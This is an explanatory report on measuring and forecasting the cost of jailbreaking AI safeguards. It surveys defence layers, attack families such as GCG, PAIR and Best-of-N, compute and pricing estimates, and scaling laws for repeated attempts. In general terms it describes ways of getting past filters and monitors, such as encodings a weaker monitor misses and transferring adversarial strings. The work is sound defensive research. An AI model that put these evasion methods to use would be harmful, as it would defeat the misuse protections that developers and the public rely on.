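# The cost of attacks on AI safeguards: measuring it, forecasting it and using the forecast

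## Safeguards, jailbreaks and what an attack costs

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI model from giving dangerous help, such as a protocol for a biological weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Developers need safeguards because the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants learn specialist knowledge in training that can help someone who means harm as well as a virologist or a network administrator. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The cost of an attack is the computing power, skilled time and model access a person needs to make a jailbreak work, plus some risk of getting caught.

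The cost of an attack matters because safeguards break. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported broadly effective jailbreaks for every system it had tested. If somebody can always break a safeguard, its value depends on how few people have the resources to do so and how long that stays true.

### The layers of protection

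Developers start with refusal training. After a model has learned from its main body of text, they train it further to decline harmful requests. Related training teaches the model to rank instructions, so that a user's message cannot switch off the developer's rules, and to reason about those rules before it answers. The results of all this training are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the model includes them.

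Filters are programs separate from the main model, often smaller AI models called classifiers. They check a user's message before the main model processes it and check the answer before the user sees it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) consider filters useful against obvious violations and known attack patterns. But indirect phrasing or an encoded message often gets past them. An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, so a filter has to check the whole conversation.

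Tightening a filter also blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block because they don't look very clearly safe. A wider margin makes it harder for attackers to disguise their requests, but it also turns away more defenders who want to check their own code, so developers don't set every filter to its strictest.

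A third layer monitors the model while it works. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the developer can scan that hidden text. If an attacker persuades a model to put its final answer into a code that the output filter cannot recognise, the reasoning may still be in plain language, because it does not have to follow the user's instructions about style. Developers can also monitor activations, the numerical signals inside the network, with a simple classifier trained to recognise the patterns that appear when the model is about to produce dangerous content. Timm and colleagues expect such monitors to be harder to fool than text filters in many cases, because they are tied to the model's own processing of what it is producing. The monitors still need careful calibration.

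The last layer concerns the customer. A company can check who gets an account, reserve sensitive capabilities for customers it has vetted, search its logs afterwards for misuse, and ban offenders. Some companies also pay outsiders who report jailbreaks. These measures affect how many answers one person gets, though they may not stop a given answer.

The layers together are harder to defeat than any one of them. An attacker has to disguise a request so that the input filter misses it but the model still understands it, and then get an answer in a form that the output filter passes. But the total effort can be less than the sum of the effort for each layer, because one trick can defeat several layers. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who converses with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. Coverage is also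 deliberately uneven. A company may build a monitor only for biological weapons and rely on refusal training for other subjects, so a single figure for "the cost of breaking this model" means little unless it specifies the kind of request.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these layers need somebody to run them. When people use a model through a company's service, every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can filter and log requests, close accounts, and fix a weakness for all users at once.

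An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can run it without the filters and monitors, and can cheaply remove its refusal training. The developer has no account to ban and cannot repair weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

Some arrangements fall between the two. A company may let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data), or may offer certain customers an interface without some of the usual filters. Both give an attacker methods that aren't available through the ordinary chat window. The cost of an attack should therefore include the access it requires as well as money and skill, because the same model can be harder to break with one kind of access than with another.

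### Universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks get a model to answer only one harmful request. A universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares it to "a reusable key" and contrasts it with a lucky one-off.

Whoever runs the test decides how many requests count as "most". Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. They score whether an answer is on target and specific enough to act on, but don't directly check whether it is accurate. The UK AI Security Institute instead looks for answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A jailbreak could meet one standard but not the other, for instance if it got the model to answer nearly every request but made the answers inaccurate. The cost of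 meeting one standard therefore can't be converted into the cost of meeting another.

### Work factor

Computer security engineers have long asked how much it costs to break a protection. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from physical security, which means comparing the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, whose strength depends on who is attacking. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one every ten seconds needs about 53 days without sleep to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

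Cryptographers measure the work needed to break a system in bits. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security strength*, a system with a strength of S bits takes roughly 2^S basic operations to break. Each extra bit doubles the work, so 112 bits take 2^32 (about four billion) times as many operations as 80 bits. A strength that was once adequate can become inadequate as attackers become able to perform more operations, and NIST no longer considers 80 bits secure enough.

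*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a work factor broadly, as the estimated effort or time an intruder would need to defeat a countermeasure, given specified expertise and resources. This definition also fits systems where the work of an attack can't be neatly counted in operations. According to the glossary's entry on vulnerabilities, a flaw may be tolerable if attacks on it are very difficult or if the attacker stands to gain little. But if the attack is easy and well understood and many people use the system, someone will probably try it.

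*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same accounting for language models. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or of attempts on which an attack works, after a fixed number of tries. In the paper's example, two models are asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both score 100%, though breaking the second took ten times the effort. Attackers have limited budgets and want a return on what they spend, so a developer can gain as much from making attacks expensive as from making them fail more often.

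Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified a weakness in the analogy with cryptography. They observed that many protections can be defeated only by indirect strategies, such as searching for a mistake in the implementation, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long such a search will take. Jailbreaks are mostly of this kind. A defender can count the possible four-letter passwords in advance, but nobody can count the prompts that would break a language model or say what fraction of all prompts they make up, so any estimate has to come from people trying to break it. Their attempts give the cost of the best attack found so far, which a better idea can suddenly lower even if the price of computing stays the same.

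Such an estimate is still useful. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that runs tests to estimate how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards, then uses the estimate in a quantitative model of how much the AI assistant adds to the risk of misuse. Knowing only that the safeguards can fail would not be enough to run such a model.

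### What the cost consists of

An attack cost is the least that an attacker with a given profile must spend to get a given amount of dangerous help from a given system as it stands on a given date. This spending has four components.

Attackers use computing power to query the target model and to run any other models that write or grade candidate prompts. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, because that count doesn't depend on the chip and can be converted into money or electricity. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of expertise, skill at manipulating language models and knowledge of the field in which the attacker wants help. Field knowledge is needed to tell which of a jailbroken model's answers are right. Access means an account, a way past identity checks, or hardware to run a downloaded model. The risk of detection includes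 losing the account, being investigated by the police, and losing the jailbreak once the developer has seen it.

These costs cannot be reduced to one sum of money until it is clear who the attacker is. An intelligence service can hire a specialist in jailbreaks, but a lone extremist with the same cash might give himself away by looking for one. Any cost figure should therefore come with an attacker profile, which states the skill, money, time and access the attacker is assumed to have. FAR.AI's price estimates, for example, assume an attacker who already has the organisation's own toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the estimates show which models are harder to break but do not give an absolute price.

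The spending also divides by time into discovery cost, the cost of first finding an attack that works, and use cost, the cost of applying a known attack. If discovery costs D and each use costs U, then n answers cost D + nU in total, or D/n + U each. With invented figures of 1,000 for discovery and 1 for each use, a single answer costs 1,001, while a thousand answers cost 2 each. Someone who is given the jailbreak for free pays 1 per answer from the start.

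Anthropic makes the same distinction in a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. "Ease of weaponization" is how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack once the attacker has it. A jailbreak may take a specialist months to find but a beginner only a minute to paste, in which case the difficulty of finding it protects the public only while the specialist keeps it secret.

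### Three awkward cases

A jailbreak copied from a public forum has almost no discovery cost for the copier, because someone else has already found it. Anthropic's scale therefore gives public techniques the full score for discoverability. But developers patch widely circulated prompts, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to do worse. They rebuilt most of the public techniques they tested, since the underlying mechanism still works when the original wording no longer does. The copied jailbreak costs almost nothing to use until developers patch it. After that, the attacker has to adapt the mechanism, which an experienced attacker can do and a novice perhaps cannot. The definition of an attack's cost therefore needs both a date and an attacker profile.

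Building a weapon or carrying out an intrusion usually takes many steps, so measuring cost per answer can make an attack that relies on single-answer jailbreaks look less costly than it is. If every step needs its own jailbreak, an attacker with forty questions has to find forty jailbreaks instead of one universal jailbreak. Anthropic's scale gives no points for breadth to a technique that works on only one software vulnerability. However, a narrow and unreliable jailbreak that turned up a new critical flaw in widely used software could still get a high rating, because that one output is dangerous by itself. The "given amount of help" in the definition therefore has to be based on the harm in question, since a single answer is enough for some harms.

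Some jailbreaks work only until the company bans the account, and whether one counts as a success depends on how soon the ban comes. Suppose a project needs 60 answers. If the company closes an account after every 20 answers, the attacker needs only three accounts. If it closes them after every two, the attacker needs thirty. Each account requires new credentials and adds another chance of exposure, so the use cost may exceed what the attacker spent on discovery.

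Saltzer and Schroeder call this type of defence "compromise recording" and give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get in, but the owner will know. They were lukewarm about it for computers, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. This is less of a worry for a hosted model, whose logs sit on the company's machines, but an open-weight model leaves its developer no record at all. A worse problem is that detection doesn't make the stolen information useless. In another of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, an army that learns the enemy has read its plan can make that plan worthless by drawing up a new one. Instructions for a weapon work just as well after the company has noticed, so a ban only stops the attacker from getting more answers.

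Detection does have one delayed effect. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* points out that using a jailbreak lowers its value, because the developer can then find and patch it more easily. An attacker with a good one may save it for a more capable model. The cost of using a rare jailbreak therefore includes its lost value, even if the queries are practically free.

### Three costs that can move in different directions

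People who say that attacks on safeguards are getting cheaper, or dearer, may have any of three quantities in mind.

Quantity A is the cost of breaking one unchanged safeguard as attack methods improve. Old methods remain available when new ones arrive, so A tends to fall or stay level. It could rise only if something the attacker relies on became scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute expects that while any model is deployed, new ways of evading its safeguards will emerge and more people will try them. A hosted safeguard seldom stays unchanged for long. Once the company patches it, attackers face a different safeguard, and the cost of breaking the old one no longer matters in practice. A downloaded model stays as it was released, so A continues to apply to it.

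Quantity B is the cost of breaking the best safeguard in service at the time. It may rise or fall, depending on the contest between developers and attackers. A developer raises B by adding a layer that existing methods cannot get past. A new method that gets past the layer lowers B again until the next repair.

Quantity C is the lowest cost of obtaining a fixed capability using any of the models and methods available to an attacker. The attacker does not care which company's model helps him. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others until he gives up, gets caught or finds a weak one.

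B is a maximum and C is a minimum, so they can diverge. Suppose that in year 1 a single hosted model can do some dangerous task, and its safeguard costs 100 units to break. By year 3 attackers have better methods, and the same safeguard would cost 30 to break if nobody had changed it. Meanwhile, the leading developer has launched a new model with more layers of safeguards, which cost 500 to break. Another developer has released an open-weight model that can do the original task, and its safeguards cost 5 to remove.

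| Quantity | What stays fixed | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one unchanged safeguard | the safeguard | 100 | 30 |
| B: the best current safeguard | nothing but the rule "take the best" | 100 | 500 |
| C: the cheapest route | the capability | 100 | 5 |

All the measurements in this example are correct. A company could truthfully announce that its safeguards are five times as strong as two years ago, even though someone who wants help with the original task now pays a twentieth of what they paid then. Tripling the 500 would not change C.

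C can also fall without a jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have given an attacker something no other tool offered. Today the same jailbreak, with identical model behaviour, scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

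B and C can coincide when a capability first appears in a single well-guarded model. The cheapest way to get the capability may then be to break that model's safeguards, so strengthening them raises C as well. This does not last. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a model at any fixed level of capability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers reach that level and it gets harder to ensure that all of them guard it. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when defenders know the capability is coming and most attackers cannot yet afford it. Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this period until someone else offers the same capability with weaker safeguards.

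## Computing power: what successive kinds of jailbreak have needed

Computing power is the easiest of the four components of an attack's cost to measure, because every attempt runs on hardware that somebody pays for. Researchers have measured it mostly for attacks on small open-weight models, where a single harmful answer costs a few cents. These measurements are still useful for comparing one attack with another and for checking whether safety training makes attacks more expensive. For attacks that rely only on repeated attempts, researchers have also fitted formulas relating the success rate to the number of attempts.

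### Five kinds of attack since 2022

People began writing jailbreaks by hand soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A typical one asked the model to play a character without rules. Writing one took a knack for phrasing, but anyone could copy one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that public templates worked on several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini, but that their wording was distinctive enough for a carefully designed filter to catch.

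In 2023 researchers automated the search with an algorithm. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of characters to a harmful request and improves the string step by step. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, so GCG works directly only on open-weight models. It also needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU). According to *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), this hardware requirement was one reason researchers looked for methods that need only the model's answers.

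*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced one such method, PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. PAIR found jailbreaks within several dozen queries, while GCG needed orders of magnitude more. PAIR succeeded on half of the requests put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on 73% of those put to Gemini. It did badly against Llama 2 and the Claude models of the time, which had extensive safety training. GCG did no better on Llama 2, succeeding on 2% of requests.

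The success of a refinement attack depends on how capable the model doing the rewriting is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target and found that more capable models are better attackers. An earlier version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, also reports that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A count of operations does not show whether an attacker has a capable enough model. Someone attacking the newest model may have no equally capable model that will help.

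*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to a request instead of rewriting it, sends it, and repeats this until it gets a harmful answer or reaches the limit on attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack got harmful answers to 89% of a standard set of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

All these attacks date from before 2025. Developers have since released new models with different safeguards, so the old percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Attackers then had to get past the filters around a model as well as its refusal training. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), automated the search for universal jailbreaks against filters that companies were using.

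| Kind of jailbreak | Computing power | Skill | Access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts (from 2022) | Almost none | A knack for phrasing, or none to copy a public prompt | An ordinary account | Developers patched well-known templates and attackers reworked them |
| Gradient-based optimisation (2023) | One to three GPU-minutes per request on small models, judging by the run times of Ehghaghi and colleagues | Machine-learning engineering, or the ability to run published code | The parameters of the target or of a similar model | Researchers developed methods that need only the model's answers |
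| Refinement by a second model (2023) | Several dozen queries, plus the running of the second model | Basic programming | An account and a capable attacking model | The attack weakened where targets became more capable than attackers |
| Mass repeated sampling (2024) | Up to 10,000 queries per request | Basic programming | An account that survives thousands of refusals | Researchers fitted formulas to forecast success from fewer attempts |
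| Automated search against deployed defences (2026) | 660,000 to 800,000 queries, costing $210 to $330, by the count of AISI | Months of expert development | Accounts exempt from bans | Anthropic and OpenAI built specific countermeasures |

Successive kinds of jailbreak have not needed steadily more computing power. Refinement needed far less than the gradient method before it. The 2026 search used many more queries than refinement, but it produced a jailbreak that also works on questions that were not used in the search. Those queries cost a few hundred dollars, which is little compared with the cost of months of a specialist's time.

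### Counting operations

In *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared attacks as different as these on one scale. They ran GCG, PAIR and a template attack against ten open-weight models of half a billion to eight billion parameters. The template attack picks at random from eight well-known disguises for a request. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and another language model judged after every step whether the answer was harmful.

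The unit of computing power here is the floating-point operation. A model with N parameters performs about 2NL operations to process L tokens (the word fragments that make up its input and output). Each step of the template attack uses one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge. Refinement also runs a model that rewrites the prompt. Each step of the gradient attack runs the target on 128 candidate strings and also computes gradients, so it needs by far the most operations.

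They then define two quantities for a limit of λ steps per request. R(λ) is the share of requests that the attack breaks within λ steps. C(λ) is the average number of operations per request within that limit, counting each request only until the attack succeeds. The *risk-compute curve* plots R against C as λ rises. The *compute to 50% risk* is the smallest C at which R reaches one half. If an attack never breaks half the requests within its limit, this value is infinite.

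This average includes the requests that the attack failed to break. If an attacker uses an average of C in computing power per request and breaks half of the requests, each harmful answer takes 2C.

### What safety training did to the price

The clearest test in the study compares Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a version given further reinforcement learning for safety. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs (trillions of operations), followed by the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

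| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | not reached; 36% | 189; 67% |
| Refinement | 31.3; 98% | 44.8; 75% |
| Templates | 21.2; 86% | 24.5; 83% |

Safety training increased the compute needed for the refinement attack by 43%. But an attacker can choose whichever attack needs the least compute, which was the template attack both before and after training. The compute needed for that attack rose by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. A developer who tested only against refinement would have overstated the improvement.

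The safety-trained model resisted the gradient attack less well than the original. The attack never succeeded on half of the requests to Qwen3-4B, but it did so on the safety-trained version with 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the extra training, which used attacks in ordinary language, and gradient methods, which find strings of characters that look nothing like those attacks. This weakness doesn't reduce the computing power needed by an attacker who can use templates, which take about an eighth as much. But it shows that one round of training can increase the computing power needed for one attack while reducing it for another.

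The average also hides large differences between subjects. For the safety-trained model, the compute that the template attack needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold, with harassment among the subjects needing the most and cybercrime among those needing the least. For cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful output per operation from the safety-trained version than from the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some subjects much more heavily than others.

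Later stages of ordinary training can also weaken protection. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. After the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, the template attack needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. After the next, based on preferences between answers, it needed 40.9 TFLOPs. For the last version, the one developers normally release, which had also been through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it needed 25.7 TFLOPs.

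The gradient attack needed twenty times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters as on the one with half a billion. Most of that increase comes from running a larger target, since a model with fourteen times the parameters takes about fourteen times as many operations to run. With templates, the compute needed rose by a factor of only 2.8.

An attacker who cannot get a model's parameters can run the gradient attack on a small open model and send the resulting strings to the target. In the study's one such test, strings developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model jailbroke Qwen3-8B on 15% of requests. The success rate then levelled off, so spending more computing power on the same attack would not have raised it to 50%.

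*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also supports the ranking of the attacks. It compared four kinds of attack by the number of operations they used and found that those which work by rewording prompts tend to give the most success for the compute. An attack could need less compute than either study found. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no attack designed around a particular defence, and they expect that such attacks would lower their figures.

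### From operations to cents

The largest amounts of compute reported in *Risk Under Pressure* are around 500 TFLOPs, which the gradient attack needed to reach 50% risk on the later versions of Tulu 3. If we assume, in round numbers, that a GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the attack takes five seconds per request and costs 5/3600 × $2, or about 0.3 cents.

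Real code runs less efficiently than that. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a gradient run over 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one Nvidia L40S, a data-centre GPU. That is 54 to 180 seconds per request, or 3 to 10 cents at the same assumed rent. Template and refinement runs took half an hour to an hour, or a cent or less per request.

The run times are probably a better guide than the operation counts, which seem to leave out some of the judging. Under the study's formula, a judge with eight billion parameters performs about 32 TFLOPs to read 2,000 tokens and give one verdict, more than the 21.2 TFLOPs reported for the entire template attack on Qwen3-4B. This discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, because even a tenfold error would leave the price of an answer at a few cents.

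For comparison, six seconds of a person's time costs ten cents at $60 an hour. On models of this size, an attacker will therefore spend more on the labor of setting up the attack and reading the answers than on computing. Anyone who has the parameters can also remove the refusal training by fine-tuning, and then needs no jailbreak. With a hosted model, the company runs the hardware and charges by the token, so the attacker's computing bill depends mainly on the number of attempts.

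### The power law for repeated attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that the success of their random attack rises with the number of attempts in a regular way:

−log(success rate) = a · k^(−b)

Here k is the number of attempts per request, the logarithm is natural, and the success rate is the share of requests on which at least one attempt works. The constant a determines the success rate on the first attempt, and b determines how much additional attempts raise it. This relation is a power law.

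Hughes and colleagues started their curve fitting from a = 3 and b = 0.3. These values give the curve a realistic shape, though they don't describe any particular model. At one attempt, the right-hand side is 3 and the success rate is e^(−3), or about 5%. At 100 attempts, the right-hand side is 0.75 and the success rate is 47%. At 10,000 attempts, they are 0.19 and 83%. Every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the right-hand side, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

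The same formula gives the number of attempts needed for a success rate S as k = (a / −log S)^(1/b). With these constants, a 90% success rate takes about 70,000 attempts per request and 99% takes about 180 million. If each attempt cost a tenth of a cent, an invented price, an attacker would spend at most $10 per request to break 83% of requests, but up to $180,000 per request to break 99%. Computing power can therefore become the main cost for an attacker who insists on an answer to the hardest questions and has no better method than trying again.

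There is usually a method that needs fewer attempts. Random changes alone took about 6,000 attempts per request to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues combined them with a long prompt full of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests, the attack took 274. The constants a and b therefore describe one attack on one model. Even without the long prompt, the attack was cheap at moderate success rates. A run with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

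This regularity also let Hughes and colleagues use the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 7,200 to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were eventually jailbroken most often.

### Where the law comes from

For a single request, one would expect the probability of having no success to fall exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. If each attempt independently succeeds with the same probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k. With p = 1%, fewer than one run in a hundred would still have no success after 500 attempts.

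Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle using data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Each request follows the exponential curve, but the requests differ enormously in difficulty. For a few, p is so small that they take thousands of attempts to succeed, and these make the average curve slower than exponential.

Suppose, for example, that a third of the requests break with probability 1 in 10 per attempt, a third with probability 1 in 1,000, and a third with probability 1 in 100,000. One attempt at each request breaks about 3% of them. A hundred attempts break nearly all of the first group and a tenth of the second, or 37% overall. Ten thousand attempts break nearly all of the first two groups and a tenth of the third, or 70% overall. Each hundredfold increase in attempts therefore breaks about another third of the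 requests, even though the chance that any given request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved in general that, for large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with single-attempt probability p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed, where success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request in the test set succeeded on that model within the budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

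A tester can therefore estimate the distribution of difficulty from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest of the curve from it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumed that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

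Their data also show that tests with few attempts can mislead, because the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a request had a lower success rate than a rival attack on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues also caution that their fitted constants belong to one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests. A different set of requests may therefore change the forecast.

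The attempts also have to differ from one another. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, submitting a blocked message a hundred times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for repetition by dividing the typical number of distinct answers per request by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 means that the attempts were different.

### Polynomial or exponential growth

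A power law implies that the last few requests take a great deal of computing power to break. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, found conditions in which this protection disappears. The researchers sampled many answers from Llama and OLMo models, first to plain harmful requests and then to the same requests with an adversarial string added.

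Without the string, the share of requests that had not yet produced a jailbreak after k samples fell slowly, roughly as the power law C·k^(−ν), where C and ν are constants. With the string, the share on weaker models fell as C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk), where μ is also a constant. The added factor shrinks exponentially with k and soon dominates.

The hardest requests explain the difference. In the polynomial case, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, so there are always some left that will take a very long time to break. A strong adversarial string gives every request at least some minimum chance of being broken at each sample. If that minimum is 1%, 500 samples leave less than 1% of even the hardest requests unbroken.

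The switch from polynomial to exponential growth depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, the growth in success became exponential on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, but stayed polynomial on a stronger OpenAI model, which the study calls GPT-Turbo-4.5. So a developer who measured only plain requests could badly overestimate the computing power needed to completely break a model with weak safety training.

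Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both parts of this account. He sent 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 requests to two small Qwen models and measured the exponent at different points on the curve. It rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, so no single power law fits.

Biroli attributes the apparent switch to exponential growth to the size of the test set. Once every request except the hardest has been broken, the curve reflects only that one, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. The switch came earlier when he drew smaller subsets of the requests and later when he drew larger ones, as this explanation predicts.

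Biroli's model covers only random changes of the same kind at every attempt. It excludes strings optimised by an algorithm, with which Halder and colleagues found exponential growth, so his experiment does not settle the question for strong attacks. Testing a larger set of requests would show which explanation is right. The exponential growth should start later as the set grows if it comes from the test set, but at the same point if it comes from a real minimum chance of failure.

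The drift in the exponent matters more than the dispute for estimating the cost of random attacks. If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, a fixed power law fitted to a short test will predict too little success in a long attack and so overestimate the cost of breaking the model. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts predicted too little success for the models that broke most often. Biroli fitted his own formula to 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 answers sampled for every version. Its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 attempts were accurate to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

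The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of formula. In Biroli's tests, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same answers, so the apparent number of attempts per harmful answer was about fifteen times higher with the stricter judge. A manual audit found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the second.

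### From single answers to a universal jailbreak

None of these curves shows how much computing power a universal jailbreak needs. A request counts as broken if any attempt at it works, and the successful attempt can be different for every request. Suppose an attacker has 40 questions, makes up to 100 attempts at each, and gets the 47% success rate of the earlier example. After up to 4,000 attempts, he has about 19 answers, possibly from 19 different prompts, and no reason to expect any of those prompts to work on the next question.

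The attack succeeds through luck over many attempts, so an attacker can't rely on a successful prompt to work again on the same question. When Hughes and colleagues retried successful text prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time.

In the formula D + nU, random sampling has almost no discovery cost D, but its use cost U stays high because the attacker must run a new search for each of the n answers. A universal jailbreak has a high D and a low U. Calculating one method's cost from the other's requires knowing how often a prompt that works on one question also works on the rest, which a success rate per request does not measure. Filters widen the gap between the two methods. In tests by AISI, random search for a reusable jailbreak failed entirely even against basic filters.

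An average over requests can mislead even an attacker who wants only single answers. Hughes and colleagues found that the order of difficulty is similar across most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so requests that are hard to jailbreak on one model tend to be hard on others. An attacker who needs answers to these requests will need much more computing power than an average success rate of 83% suggests.

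### When the defender also spends more

In the attacks described so far, only the attacker added computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, let the defender add it too. The defender used *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks a model, adds the successful attacks to the training data, trains the model on that data and repeats. The attacker ran more steps of an automated search such as GCG.

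Adversarial training at first cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But attackers could restore their success by using more compute, and they needed a smaller proportional increase than the defender. If a developer doubled the compute for adversarial training, attackers could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own.

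On a plot with logarithmic axes, the attacker's compute rises with the developer's training compute along a line with a slope below 1. A hypothetical slope of 0.5 would mean that a developer who uses 100 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slope compares only rates of growth. The two uses of compute also differ, because the developer trains once for all users, while the attacker in these experiments had to run a new computation for every input he wanted to get through.

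Without safety training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks and easier on others. With a given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computing power to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could gain the advantage in the long run if this trend continues, but the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested.

The experiments also differ from attacks on a modern chatbot, because Howe and colleagues worked mostly with classifiers, models that sort texts into two groups such as spam and legitimate email. The largest models in the two families they used had about 12 billion and 14 billion parameters. Many filters are classifiers too, so the results may apply better to them than to the refusal training of a large model. Adversarial training was the only defence for which they varied the computing power, and how well it protected against a new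 kind of attack depended on the attack. Models trained against GCG also resisted a weaker automated attack. When the hostile text moved from the end of a message to a point shortly before the end, the larger models kept most of their resistance, but no model gained reliable protection against hostile text at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues kept the attacker's algorithms fixed, so better algorithms would shift the balance further toward the attacker. *Claudini* (2026) showed that AI agents can now improve such algorithms while the computing budget for each attack stays fixed.

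A developer can also use computing power to defend a model at the time of use, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) plots the defender's reasoning against the attacker's resources, such as the length of a prompt or the number of queries. In one set of tests, o1-preview and o1-mini, since superseded, browsed web pages in which an attacker had hidden instructions. The paper reports that longer reasoning largely improved their resistance, and that raising the number of hidden instructions from 1 to 256 did not help the attacker much. Unlike adversarial training, this defence requires extra computing power for every question, including those from the great majority of users who mean no harm.

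## Expertise: the hours that specialists need

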